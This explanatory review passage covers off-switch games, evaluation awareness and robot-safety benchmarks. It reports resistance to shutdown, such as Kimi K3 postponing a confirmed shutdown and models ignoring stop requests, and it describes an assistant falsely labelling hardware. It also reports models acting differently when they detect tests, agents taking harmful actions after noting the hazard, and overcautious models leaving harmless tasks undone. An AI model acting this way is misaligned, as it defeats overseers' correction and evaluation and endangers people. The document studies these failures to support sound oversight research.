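Here π(U) is the probability that the person permits an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions follow U closely. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the person pressed the switch at random.

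A designer could make the robot less certain about U than its evidence warrants. In simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The incentive also depends on the person being the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

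### When each side knows something the other does not

The person in this game knows everything that matters, which is unrealistic if the agent has read a million lines of code that the person has not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) lets the person and the assistant each observe only part of the situation. The assistant still chooses between acting, waiting and switching off, and the person still gets to decide only if the assistant waits. Both receive the same payoff.

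In one example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code. Not running it has a payoff of 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
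| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on version 2.0. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

Under the best policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks first only with modern code. The person then knows that any request is for modern code, and refuses the request on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses the switch half the time even though it shares the person's goal and the person makes no mistakes.

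Asking works as a signal here because the assistant has no other way to describe the code. If it could use a single bit to tell the person which type it had, it could always wait and let the person decide. The average payoff would then be 2, the highest possible.

### Higher payoffs with less deference

When an agent and a person share a goal, giving either one more information never lowers the best payoff they can achieve together. Garber and colleagues prove this using an extension of Blackwell's theorem to two-player games with a common goal. One set of observations is at least as good as another in every such game exactly when adding noise separately to each player's observations, possibly with a shared random draw, can turn the first set into the second. Letting either player send more messages also never lowers the best payoff.

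The assistant's deference is predictable only in two extreme cases. Always waiting is an optimal policy if the assistant's observation adds nothing to what the person knows about the situation, and never waiting is optimal if the person's observation adds nothing to what the assistant knows. In other cases, giving the person more information or the assistant less can make the assistant wait less often. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the full version of the same work, gives the examples below.

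| What changes | Best average payoff | How often the assistant waits |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees more: the full version number instead of its first digit | 1.00 → 1.33 | 100% → 50% |
| The assistant sees less: it can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many" | 1.83 → 1.67 | 67% → 33% |
| The person can say less: no message instead of one bit | 1.30 → 1.00 | 40% → 20% |

The first row is a variant of the file example with three versions and two types of code.

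| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

A person who sees only the first digit refuses whenever it is 1, because the possible losses outweigh the gains, so waiting avoids the −2. A person who sees the full number permits the code on version 1.1, to get the +3 from type B, and refuses on version 1.0. With type A code, waiting would now incur the −2 on version 1.1 and forgo the +1 on version 1.0, so the assistant runs type A without asking. The average payoff rises, but the chance of a harmful outcome also rises, from zero to one in six.

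The second row limits what the agent observes. The assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a program, which always helps a novice (+2, +3 or +4 for few, some or many bugs) but helps an expert only if there are many (−4, −1 or +2). The person knows their own skill but not the number of bugs. With full information, the assistant asks first when there are few or some bugs, and an expert refuses. When there are many, it fixes them without asking, because both novices and experts gain. If it cannot tell some bugs from many, asking in both cases would lead experts to refuse help they need, so it acts without asking in both. Limiting what this assistant observes therefore lowers the payoff and makes it act without asking more often.

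Giving the assistant more messages can have the same effect. In another example, it always waits if it can send no messages, waits only in rare cases if it can choose between two, and goes back to always waiting if it has enough messages to describe everything it sees. In the published version, though, an assistant with two messages earns exactly as much by always waiting as by waiting rarely. Raising one payoff by half breaks the tie and makes the claim correct.

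People do not always treat a robot's request for approval as a sign of a hazard. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket its operator cannot see. The planned grasp is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, which gives the grasp an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so the operator would approve it if asked. In this model the robot cannot cancel the grasp itself, and asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so it goes ahead and topples the stack. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator stops the grasp when asked. Tong suggests designing interfaces in which requests are rare enough to be informative.

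### When a helpful assistant hides information

In Emmons and colleagues' model, an action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effect on the world but give the person strictly more information.

In one example, a person wants to install CUDA, a software package for graphics processors, and sees a list of available versions. Only the assistant knows which ones work with the person's other software. It cannot send messages, but it can remove versions from the list, and its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If two of six versions are compatible, this raises the person's chance of choosing one that works from one in three to certainty.

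This is consistent with the theorem that information has non-negative value if the comparison covers the assistant's whole policy. The short list by itself is less informative than the full one, but a person who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns from it which versions are compatible, which the full list could not have told them. When interference is judged over whole policies, there is always an optimal pair of policies without it, because the person can ignore any extra detail, as in Blackwell's theorem. Individual actions that interfere are also unnecessary if the assistant has no private information or can tell the person everything it knows.

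Those results require the person to respond optimally, and interference can be useful if the person does not. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant wants to know whether they prefer graphics processors for later jobs. If the person picks the better computer, the assistant learns nothing about that preference from the choice. It can learn the preference by falsely labelling one of the computers as having a graphics processor. The assistant still has this incentive if it can tell the person things, but not if the person can also tell the assistant their preferences.

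An assistant may also withhold information to simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes. In a model by Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary shows which setting is right, and a long manual also gives its value. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose correctly more often when more is at stake. With the manual, the person chooses correctly 73% of the time if the right setting is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time if it is worth 7, for an average payoff of 3.86. With only the summary, the right setting is worth 4 on average and the person chooses it 98% of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

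### Keeping an agent ignorant of people

An agent needs some understanding of people to manipulate them, so a designer might try to withhold that understanding. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue for more research on highly capable systems that do not model human preferences or behaviour.

Their main argument is that people can check a system's work more reliably if the system hasn't modelled people. Suppose an AI system designs a city transport network that looks good to human reviewers. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that suits the reviewers instead of the passengers. A design that looks good is more likely to be good if the system has learned only about transport. In information-theoretic terms, modelling people raises the mutual information between the system's output and the reviewers' judgement, which makes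 the review less independent.

Kumar and Garrabrant also expect programming errors to be less dangerous in a system that knows little about people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a goal, a system meant to satisfy human values would work against those values, whereas one meant to solve puzzles would just fail at puzzles.

They also explain why the idea may fail. It is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want, and written specifications usually leave out something important. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer, and a transport network is built for people. Systems that model people may also perform better. They conclude that a designer should model people very well or not at all, and should decide which at the outset.

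Withholding data may not be enough, because an agent with a lot of computing power could work out a great deal about people from very little data. A stricter proposal would also control the agent's calculations. Before each calculation, an overseer program would estimate how much the result would improve predictions of a particular person's responses, and would block the calculation if the improvement was too large. The agent could still think freely about other subjects, such as chemistry.

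The proposal's author found serious faults in it. A plan that people will accept contains information about what people accept, so the overseer would have to block useful work along with manipulation. The agent also learns from each veto that the blocked calculation was informative about the person. A permitted calculation might run a more capable agent that deceives the overseer. An agent might also manipulate people without a detailed model of them, by applying simple statistics to records of their behaviour.

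Ignorance of people also weakens the reason for deference in the off-switch game, where the robot waits because it treats the person's decision as evidence of what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot instead treats the switch as a random event, like lightning, waiting never beats the better of its other two choices. A designer who keeps an agent ignorant of people therefore has to give it another reason to accept correction.

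### From ideal agents to trained models

These theorems describe agents that share the person's goal, know the rules of the game and play the best possible pair of policies. Most of the models put no penalty on asking, and many involve only one decision. Finding the best policies is also hard. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given payoff is achievable in their game is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case.

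Shared goals are probably the least safe assumption. Garber and colleagues note that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, so a policy that maximises it by avoiding the switch may be undesirable. In the file example, suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 has a true payoff of −9 instead of −1, and only the person knows this. The policy the assistant calculates to be best then averages −0.25. If it always waited, the person would refuse every time and the payoff would be 0. Waiting gives the person a chance to correct an error in the assistant's calculation, a benefit which that calculation leaves out.

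Some designs therefore do not rely on the agent's uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the agent's incentive to defer comes from the rewards it learns. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game and gives the agent several separate goals, including a penalty for moves that permanently remove future options.

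The theorems do not predict what a trained language model will do, because training may not produce an optimal assistant. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, an optimal assistant turns on error logging so that the person can see whether an installation failed. They contrast this with earlier work showing that training on human feedback can reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested deference directly by inserting stop requests into recorded agent sessions. In the main runs, the agent's instructions identified a trusted operator, and the agent could check whether a request carried that operator's signature. Other runs had no such check. A separate test, also without the check, placed stop requests in the data the agent was reading, and the right response was to ignore them. The table gives results on a set of command-line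 tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

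When the models could not check who had sent a request to stop, those most willing to stop for a genuine request were generally also the easiest to stop with a false one. The off-switch game excludes this problem because only the person can press the switch. Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when they could check the sender, so more information went with more deference. The runs without the check also named no trusted operator, which may explain part of the difference.

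The models sometimes failed to comply even after confirming that a request was genuine. In recorded sessions with real software developers, they failed to stop in 1.4% of cases, and about three fifths of those failures came after the check had confirmed the signature. In other tasks, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". An ideal assistant would have treated the confirmed request as evidence that stopping was better than finishing.

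## How agents tell tests from deployment, and what removing the cues achieves

Biyani and colleagues' shutdown tests are useful to a model's owner only if the model would behave the same way in real use. Every safety test depends on that assumption, which fails if an agent recognises that it is being tested and acts differently.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise tests. A test cue is any feature of an agent's input that differs between tests and deployment, such as a file path containing the word "testbed" or, for a robot, the unnaturally plain surfaces of a simulator. An observation limit that hides these cues is meant to keep the examiner's evidence valid, and doesn't directly prevent any harm.

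Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of the runs it classifies as real use and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, it misbehaves in 0.1% of test runs and 1% of real ones. An examiner who runs the test 1,000 times will see about one failure and underestimate the real rate tenfold. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, compares such an agent to malware that looks for signs of an analyst's sandbox and stays harmless while it finds them.

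### How far behaviour can differ

Santos-Grueiro derived a limit on the difference between an agent's expected loss in tests and in deployment. Let B be the largest possible loss, and let I be the mutual information between everything the agent observes and whether it is in a test. I is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Then

gap in expected loss ≤ B × √(2I)

The proof assumes that tests and deployment are equally likely, and it has three steps.

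1. Compare the agent's actions in the two settings. Their total variation distance, V, is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. If an agent deletes files in 5% of tests and 25% of deployments, and otherwise leaves them alone, V is 0.2. The gap in expected loss is at most B × V. It reaches that value if every action that is more common in deployment costs B and every other action costs nothing.
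2. Relate V to information. Average the two distributions of actions, so that each lies at a distance of V/2 from the average. By Pinsker's inequality, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at least twice the square of that distance, or V²/2. The mean of the two divergences from the average is exactly the mutual information between the action and the setting. V is therefore at most the square root of twice that information.
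3. Apply the data processing inequality. The agent chooses its action from its observations, so the action cannot carry more information about the setting than the observations do.

(Santos-Grueiro's appendix includes an extra factor of 2, which is unnecessary when the loss lies between 0 and B.)

If I is 0.02 nats, the gap is at most √0.04 × B = 0.2B. A cue that points to the right setting 60% of the time carries almost exactly that much information. An agent that does harm when, and only when, this cue points to deployment will do harm in 60% of deployments and 40% of tests, so it reaches the limit.

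Weak cues add up over a long session. If an agent receives 25 such cues and their errors are independent, I can be as high as 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 nats. The limit is then √1 × B = B, which adds no constraint, because two losses between 0 and B cannot differ by more than B. The table compares the limit with what an agent could achieve by following the majority of its cues.

| Independent cues, each right 60% of the time | How often the majority is right | Limit on the gap | Largest gap an agent could produce |
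|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.20B | 0.20B |
| 5 | 68% | 0.45B | 0.37B |
| 25 | 85% | B | 0.69B |
| 101 | 98% | B | 0.96B |

The proof compares only actions, although the same action can do different harm in a test and in deployment. If an agent runs the same command to delete a database in both settings, its actions can't be used to tell the settings apart, and the formula gives a gap of zero. But the command destroys a worthless copy in the test and a company's records in deployment, so the real gap could be as large as B. The proof doesn't cover this case, although Santos-Grueiro's definition allows it by letting the loss depend on the setting. An examiner can avoid the problem by scoring each test action by the harm it would do in deployment.

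A large value of I permits a gap but doesn't cause one. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their success. Telling them what the evaluation was supposed to measure made them substantially more successful if the description was right and substantially less successful if it was wrong. The purpose of a test may therefore be the most important cue to hide.

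### What models can detect

*Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from early 2025, examined which features make a scenario seem artificial. It found that multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test in chat, while typing errors made a conversation seem real. In agents' sessions, placeholder file names and simplified tools suggested a test, and a user who changed the requirements partway through suggested real use. The researchers tried 162 ways of asking a model whether a scenario was real, and the wording affected the answers.

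That project led to *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing scores 0.5, and always rating the test higher scores 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' sessions.

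*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with 12 newer models, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. If a model's ratings of tests and of real sessions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 means it can classify about 81% of transcripts correctly. At that accuracy, an agent that did harm whenever it judged a session to be real could produce a gap of about 0.6B.

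Small differences between these scores mean little, because the method affects them. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in how test-like real sessions looked depended on which model wrote the replies. All the judges, including those from other companies, found sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Questions chosen to suit one model also lowered other models' scores by up to 0.08. GPT-5.4 even gave conflicting answers about the same transcripts of some software repairs and office tasks. It almost always chose real use when asked about the motivation behind the tasks, but usually chose a test when asked where the transcripts came from.

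These scores measure what models can detect when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted, and they assume that the models answer honestly. Searching a model's output for remarks about tests can instead underestimate what it notices, because it misses whatever the model leaves unsaid. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured both internal signs of test detection and remarks about tests in six open models. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test questions contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. The test questions and real conversations also differed in topic and style, so the classifier may have partly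 detected those differences.

The cues models use seem to change with size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and artificial details, such as invented names, made up over 90% of the reasons given. Near 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or reasoning about why someone would ask the question.

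Singh and Chaudhary also traced two models' answers to individual words and symbols. In Phi-3 Mini, 5% of the words and symbols supplied about 70% of the evidence that a prompt was a test, compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. Cues are easier to delete when they are concentrated in a few symbols than when they are spread across the whole prompt. The models' explanations may not reflect how they reached their answers, and the study included no model close to the size of today's best.

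Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Environment-driven suspicion comes from flaws in the simulation, such as a tool that returns implausible output. Task-driven suspicion comes from the task itself, such as a request to help weaken another model's tendency to preserve itself. UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.

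A test can still be valid when the task itself makes the agent suspect it is being tested. Suppose half of an examiner's tests involve sensitive research, but only one real session in 1,000 does. A sensitive request is then strong evidence of a test. But if the sensitive tests look just like the sensitive real sessions, the agent will be equally suspicious in both, and its behavior in the tests will still predict its behavior in the real sessions. The cues that matter are those that distinguish tests from real sessions of the same kind.

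Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often recognise tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more broadly that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour appear to be weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

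### Stripping cues from the input

The most direct response is to edit the tests. Singh and Chaudhary took 200 prompts that their models had confidently classified as tests. They used another language model to replace wording that suggested a test with equivalent wording that suggested real use. They also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with tests. The table shows how often each method changed a model's answer from "test" to "deployment".

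| Model | Rewriting | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 46.5% | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% | 39.0% | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5% | 23.5% | 69.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0% | 41.0% | 78.0% |
| Average of all six models | 48.2% | 27.0% | 70.6% |

Even with both methods, the models recognised almost three tests in ten. The measure counts only changes in the model's answer to a question about its situation, so it doesn't show whether the model would behave differently or whether the rewritten prompt still tests the same thing.

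Removing most of the cues can still leave more than half of the largest possible gap. In the earlier example with 25 weak cues, removing 20 of them would reduce that gap from 0.69B to 0.37B.

Developers can remove some cues without changing the task, for example by giving a folder called "testbed" an ordinary name. Other cues are part of the task. Removing the answer options from a multiple-choice question makes it a different and usually harder question. An agent that maintains a company's software needs to know whether a database is the live one or a copy for experiments, but this information is also a strong cue to whether the agent is being tested. If a developer hides it everywhere, the agent must either treat every database as live, which slows its work, or risk deleting customers' records.

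A developer can sometimes avoid this drawback by changing the deployment instead. The bound depends on how tests and real use differ, so giving real sessions the same folder names and message format as the tests works as well as editing the tests, and the agent keeps everything it needs. This is practical for a company that controls its agent's software, but the company can't change what users ask for.

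### Training a model to ignore the cue

A developer can also train the model not to use a cue, instead of hiding it. Santos-Grueiro tested this on two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A small classifier learns to read the cue from the activity in the model's last layer, while the model learns to do its task and make the classifier fail. A setting called the pressure determines how much weight training gives to making the classifier fail. If the classifier does no better than guessing, it can no longer read the cue from that layer, but a different classifier might, or the cue might be readable in another layer.

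The experiments used simple stand-ins for test cues. Santos-Grueiro gave the models three faults that each appeared only when a particular cue was present, then gradually increased the pressure.

| Fault and its cue | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Says the Earth is flat if the user's profile says "Flat Earther" | Stopped only near the highest pressure, well after the cue had become undecodable | Stopped at moderate pressure while the cue was still decodable, then returned |
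| Adds a command that deletes a database table if the year is 2026 | Never stopped | Stopped at moderate pressure, then returned |
| Reveals a secret key in debug mode | Stopped at high pressure, just as the cue became undecodable | Stopped, returned, then stopped again |

Llama's flat-Earth answers show that training can suppress a fault while its cue remains decodable. The model presumably still registered the user's profile but no longer acted on it. Under more pressure the fault came back, perhaps because the model had come to encode the profile in another way. The paper contradicts itself on whether the cue for Llama's database fault stayed decodable.

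Qwen's flat-Earth answers are more worrying for an auditor. The classifier could no longer detect the cue once the pressure reached about half its maximum, but the model kept giving the false answer until the pressure was nearly at its maximum. Santos-Grueiro proposes that developers publish an "invariance certificate" reporting how well such a classifier can tell tests from deployment. A favorable certificate would have been misleading here, because the information was still affecting the answers by a route that the classifier missed. Santos-Grueiro accepts that a certificate should be only one piece of evidence in deciding whether to release a model.

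The evidence is also thin, because each training run lasted 80 steps and each fault was judged on a single fixed prompt. Real tests differ from deployment in many ways at once, and nobody would have a complete list of those differences to train against.

Training against a cue can also make a model ignore useful context. The models could still do their basic tasks, but the check for this was as narrow as the check for the fault. A model that has learned to ignore the year might also fail to notice that a contract has expired or a software version is out of date. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that performance may suffer on tasks that properly depend on deployment conditions. Unlike editing a test prompt, this training changes the model that users receive, so any loss of performance affects them too.

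A model could instead keep the information and learn to behave the same way in tests and deployment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave this way, but it may mention that it suspects a test. In terms of the proof, this reduces the information that the model's actions carry about the setting without changing its observations, so the model loses no context.

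Examiners can't easily check whether removing the cues has worked, because they have only the model's behaviour in tests and whatever real use they can observe. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, partly by inspecting its internal activity, and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, this figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

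### Making tests resemble real use

Souly and colleagues made the test environment more realistic without changing the model. They started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the output of the tools that another model calls. Its simulations often had suspiciously convenient tools and output that looked fake. Souly and colleagues studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends in normal operation, then copied its instructions and tools.

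They checked the result against real sessions in which their own staff had used Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the simulator reran the tasks. The models then saw one real and one simulated session and had to pick the simulated one. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Because the tasks were the same in both, this suggests that the new environment had removed most of the suspicion caused by the environment itself.

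Li and colleagues' results show a weakness in the comparison. All the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulations that contained its own replies, so the models could have responded to differences in writing style as well as realism.

When the tasks gave the models a chance to sabotage safety research, they could still tell simulations from real sessions. Their reasoning often included remarks on how sensitive the work was. When the models could reason first, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 17.1% of these cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Both rates were lower without reasoning.

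Petri can also rewind a conversation when the model voices suspicion and try a different approach. Counting only the final attempt lowers the measured rate of suspicion, but Souly and colleagues note that it may select conversations in which the simulator missed the suspicion. Repeated rewinding could therefore lead examiners to find models that don't voice suspicion rather than tests that are convincing.

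Building tests from real conversations can supply much of the realism. Williams, Raymond and Carroll (2025) at OpenAI proposed taking a conversation from actual use, deleting the model's last reply and having a new model write a replacement. Everything the user wrote is then genuine. Li and colleagues found that even after the new model had rewritten up to the last nine messages, the identity of the original model still accounted for 8–11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation looked.

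The main advantage of realistic tests over stripping cues or training against them is that the agent keeps all the context it would have in deployment. But users lose some privacy when their conversations become test material, and removing names and personal details to protect them may create new cues. An examiner can't let the agent resend a real email or repeat a real payment, so someone has to simulate the tools, and each simulated result could contain a mistake. Records of past use also contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that safety tests most need to cover.

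A convincing simulation also makes it harder for an agent to be sure that a real situation is not a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people it thought were simulated.

### Sealed simulated worlds

In the 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell proposed raising AI agents inside a simulated world that contains no knowledge of computers or AI, for example one with medieval technology. The agents could not suspect they were in a simulation because they would have no concept of one. Researchers would watch how the agents treated one another when they had power to help or harm, and keep the designs that produced the most caring agents. They would use those designs only later for agents that learn about the real world.

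Cannell's proposal works differently from making tests resemble deployment, because it relies on the agent not knowing what the difference between them means. A medieval village looks nothing like an office computer, so an agent's observations would reveal almost perfectly which setting it was in. With tests and deployment equally likely, the mutual information, I, would be close to its maximum of 0.69 nats, and Santos-Grueiro's bound would rule nothing out.

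That ignorance would be hard to arrange for today's language models, which learn from text full of computers, AI and discussions of AI tests. Heidari and colleagues found that one family of models could internally separate test prompts from real ones before any training as assistants. Developers would have to build a new collection of text that leaves out not only this material but also stories about dreams, puppets and deceiving gods, which convey the idea of a false world. Even then, a capable agent might work out the idea after noticing that distant objects lack detail or that the same events recur. Researchers who step in to correct a problem would give it further evidence.

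Even a perfectly sealed simulation would not test how an agent behaves after it moves to the real world. An agent that cares for its neighbours in a simulated village shows only how it behaves when it believes that world is the only one. Once it learns about computers, copies of itself and the people who watched it, it has new options and new reasons to use them. The researchers would be testing a design and assuming that agents with the same design turn out alike after a very different education. They could check part of that assumption by releasing knowledge in stages and testing the agents after each one, but the later stages would make the agents suspect again that they are being tested, which the seal was meant to prevent.

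A sealed world removes more useful context than any of the other responses. An agent trained in a world without computers can't write software, search the web or help with modern medicine, so its developers can test its character but almost none of the work they want it to do. They would then have to train it again before anyone could use it.

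## What agents do when they believe they are being tested

Hiding test cues makes the most sense if agents behave better when they suspect a test. Some do, but in several experiments and incidents from 2026, agents did more harm when they believed nothing around them was real. The format of a task can also change what an agent does, whether or not it suspects a test.

### The same hazards in six formats

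*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six vision-language models eleven tasks for a robot arm, six in a laboratory and five in a family kitchen. Each instruction sounds harmless but is dangerous in that scene. In one task, a person asks the robot to light a candle that stands just below a curtain. In another, the robot must prepare a buffer solution from two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. The only safe response is to decline and tell someone. If the model declines, the person insists up to three times.

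In the simplest format, the model reads a description of the scene and says what an imagined robot should do. Another chat format tells the model that it is the robot. The image format replaces the description with a picture, and the plan format asks for a full list of robot commands based on a text log from the sensors. In the two step-by-step formats, the model gives one command at a time and observes the result through either an updated text log or the cameras of a simulated arm. The facts that reveal the hazard are available in every format.

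Each model attempted each task ten times per format. Including harmless versions of the tasks and versions with a safe way to comply, this produced 11,480 episodes. The table gives the share of hazardous episodes in which the model did the dangerous thing, including after the person insisted.

| Model | Chat, imagined robot | Chat, as the robot | Image | Plan | Step by step, text | Step by step, simulator |
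|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 1% | 21% | 49% | 48% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 15% | 24% | 38% | 48% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 39% | 59% | 60% | 83% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 4% | 10% | 7% | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 5% | 9% | 5% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 11% | 21% | 31% | 28% | 23% |
| All models | 14% | 13% | 24% | 32% | 38% | 47% |

The overall rate rose from 14% to 47%, with increases in all eleven tasks. The whole increase came from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, which are open-weight models that anyone can download. Using an image instead of prose added 11 percentage points, and this was the only single step whose effect could be distinguished from chance with eleven tasks.

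Someone who used the chat results to choose a robot's controller could pick the less safe model. In the first format, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looked much safer than Claude Fable 5.2, with a rate of 2% compared with 25%. In the simulator, DeepSeek's rate was 80% and Claude's was 23%.

An ideal decision-maker would act the same way in every format, because the relevant facts are the same. A learned policy has to extract those facts from the format it is given, which is harder in some formats than in others. The text includes the curtain's height above the candle, but with a picture the model has to estimate it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never lit the candle in chat or in the step-by-step text format, but it did so in nine of ten episodes with a picture and in all ten in the simulator.

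A text log can also mislead models more than camera images do. In one task, a person asks for a mug that is only a photograph on a monitor. In the text log, the mug is "on the screen", which most models took to mean on top of the monitor. Models tried to pick it up in 50 of 60 episodes with the text log and 30 of 60 with the cameras.

The format also changes what the model does with the facts, since in chat it gives an opinion on an instruction, while in the step-by-step formats it chooses the next command partway through a series of small jobs. The models put a kitchen knife in a child's toy box in 4 of 240 episodes that asked for a single answer, and in 69 of 120 step-by-step episodes. Alt suggests that safety training covers conversations far better than robot control. The steady rates of the GPT and Claude models fit this explanation if their training included more work with tools, but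 the experiment could not test it.

Some of the difference may come from the scoring. A language model judged the single answers, while the simulator's records determined the scores for the step-by-step episodes. The judge agreed with Alt on 48 of 50 answers, but it had scored only three of those as unsafe, so its accuracy on unsafe answers is uncertain.

### Noticing the hazard and acting anyway

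Better perception alone would not fix these failures, because the model had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe episodes. The share was 90% for single answers and 55% in the step-by-step formats. If better perception had prevented every unsafe step-by-step episode in which the model did not flag the hazard, the unsafe rate in those formats would have fallen from 43% to 23%. These figures are rough, since the GPT models show little of their reasoning and may have detected hazards without mentioning them.

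In one simulator episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that bleach and hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to "pour and then mention" this in its report, and poured. In other episodes, models declined at first but gave way when the person insisted. They gave way in 10% of the chat episodes in which they had first declined, and in 22% of the step-by-step ones. Across all formats, about three quarters of these reversals followed the person's first reply, which offered reassurance but gave no sign that the person knew about the hazard. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 hazardous step-by-step episodes, but declined and then gave way in another 54. The GPT models never gave way, but they left 19–28% of the harmless tasks unfinished.

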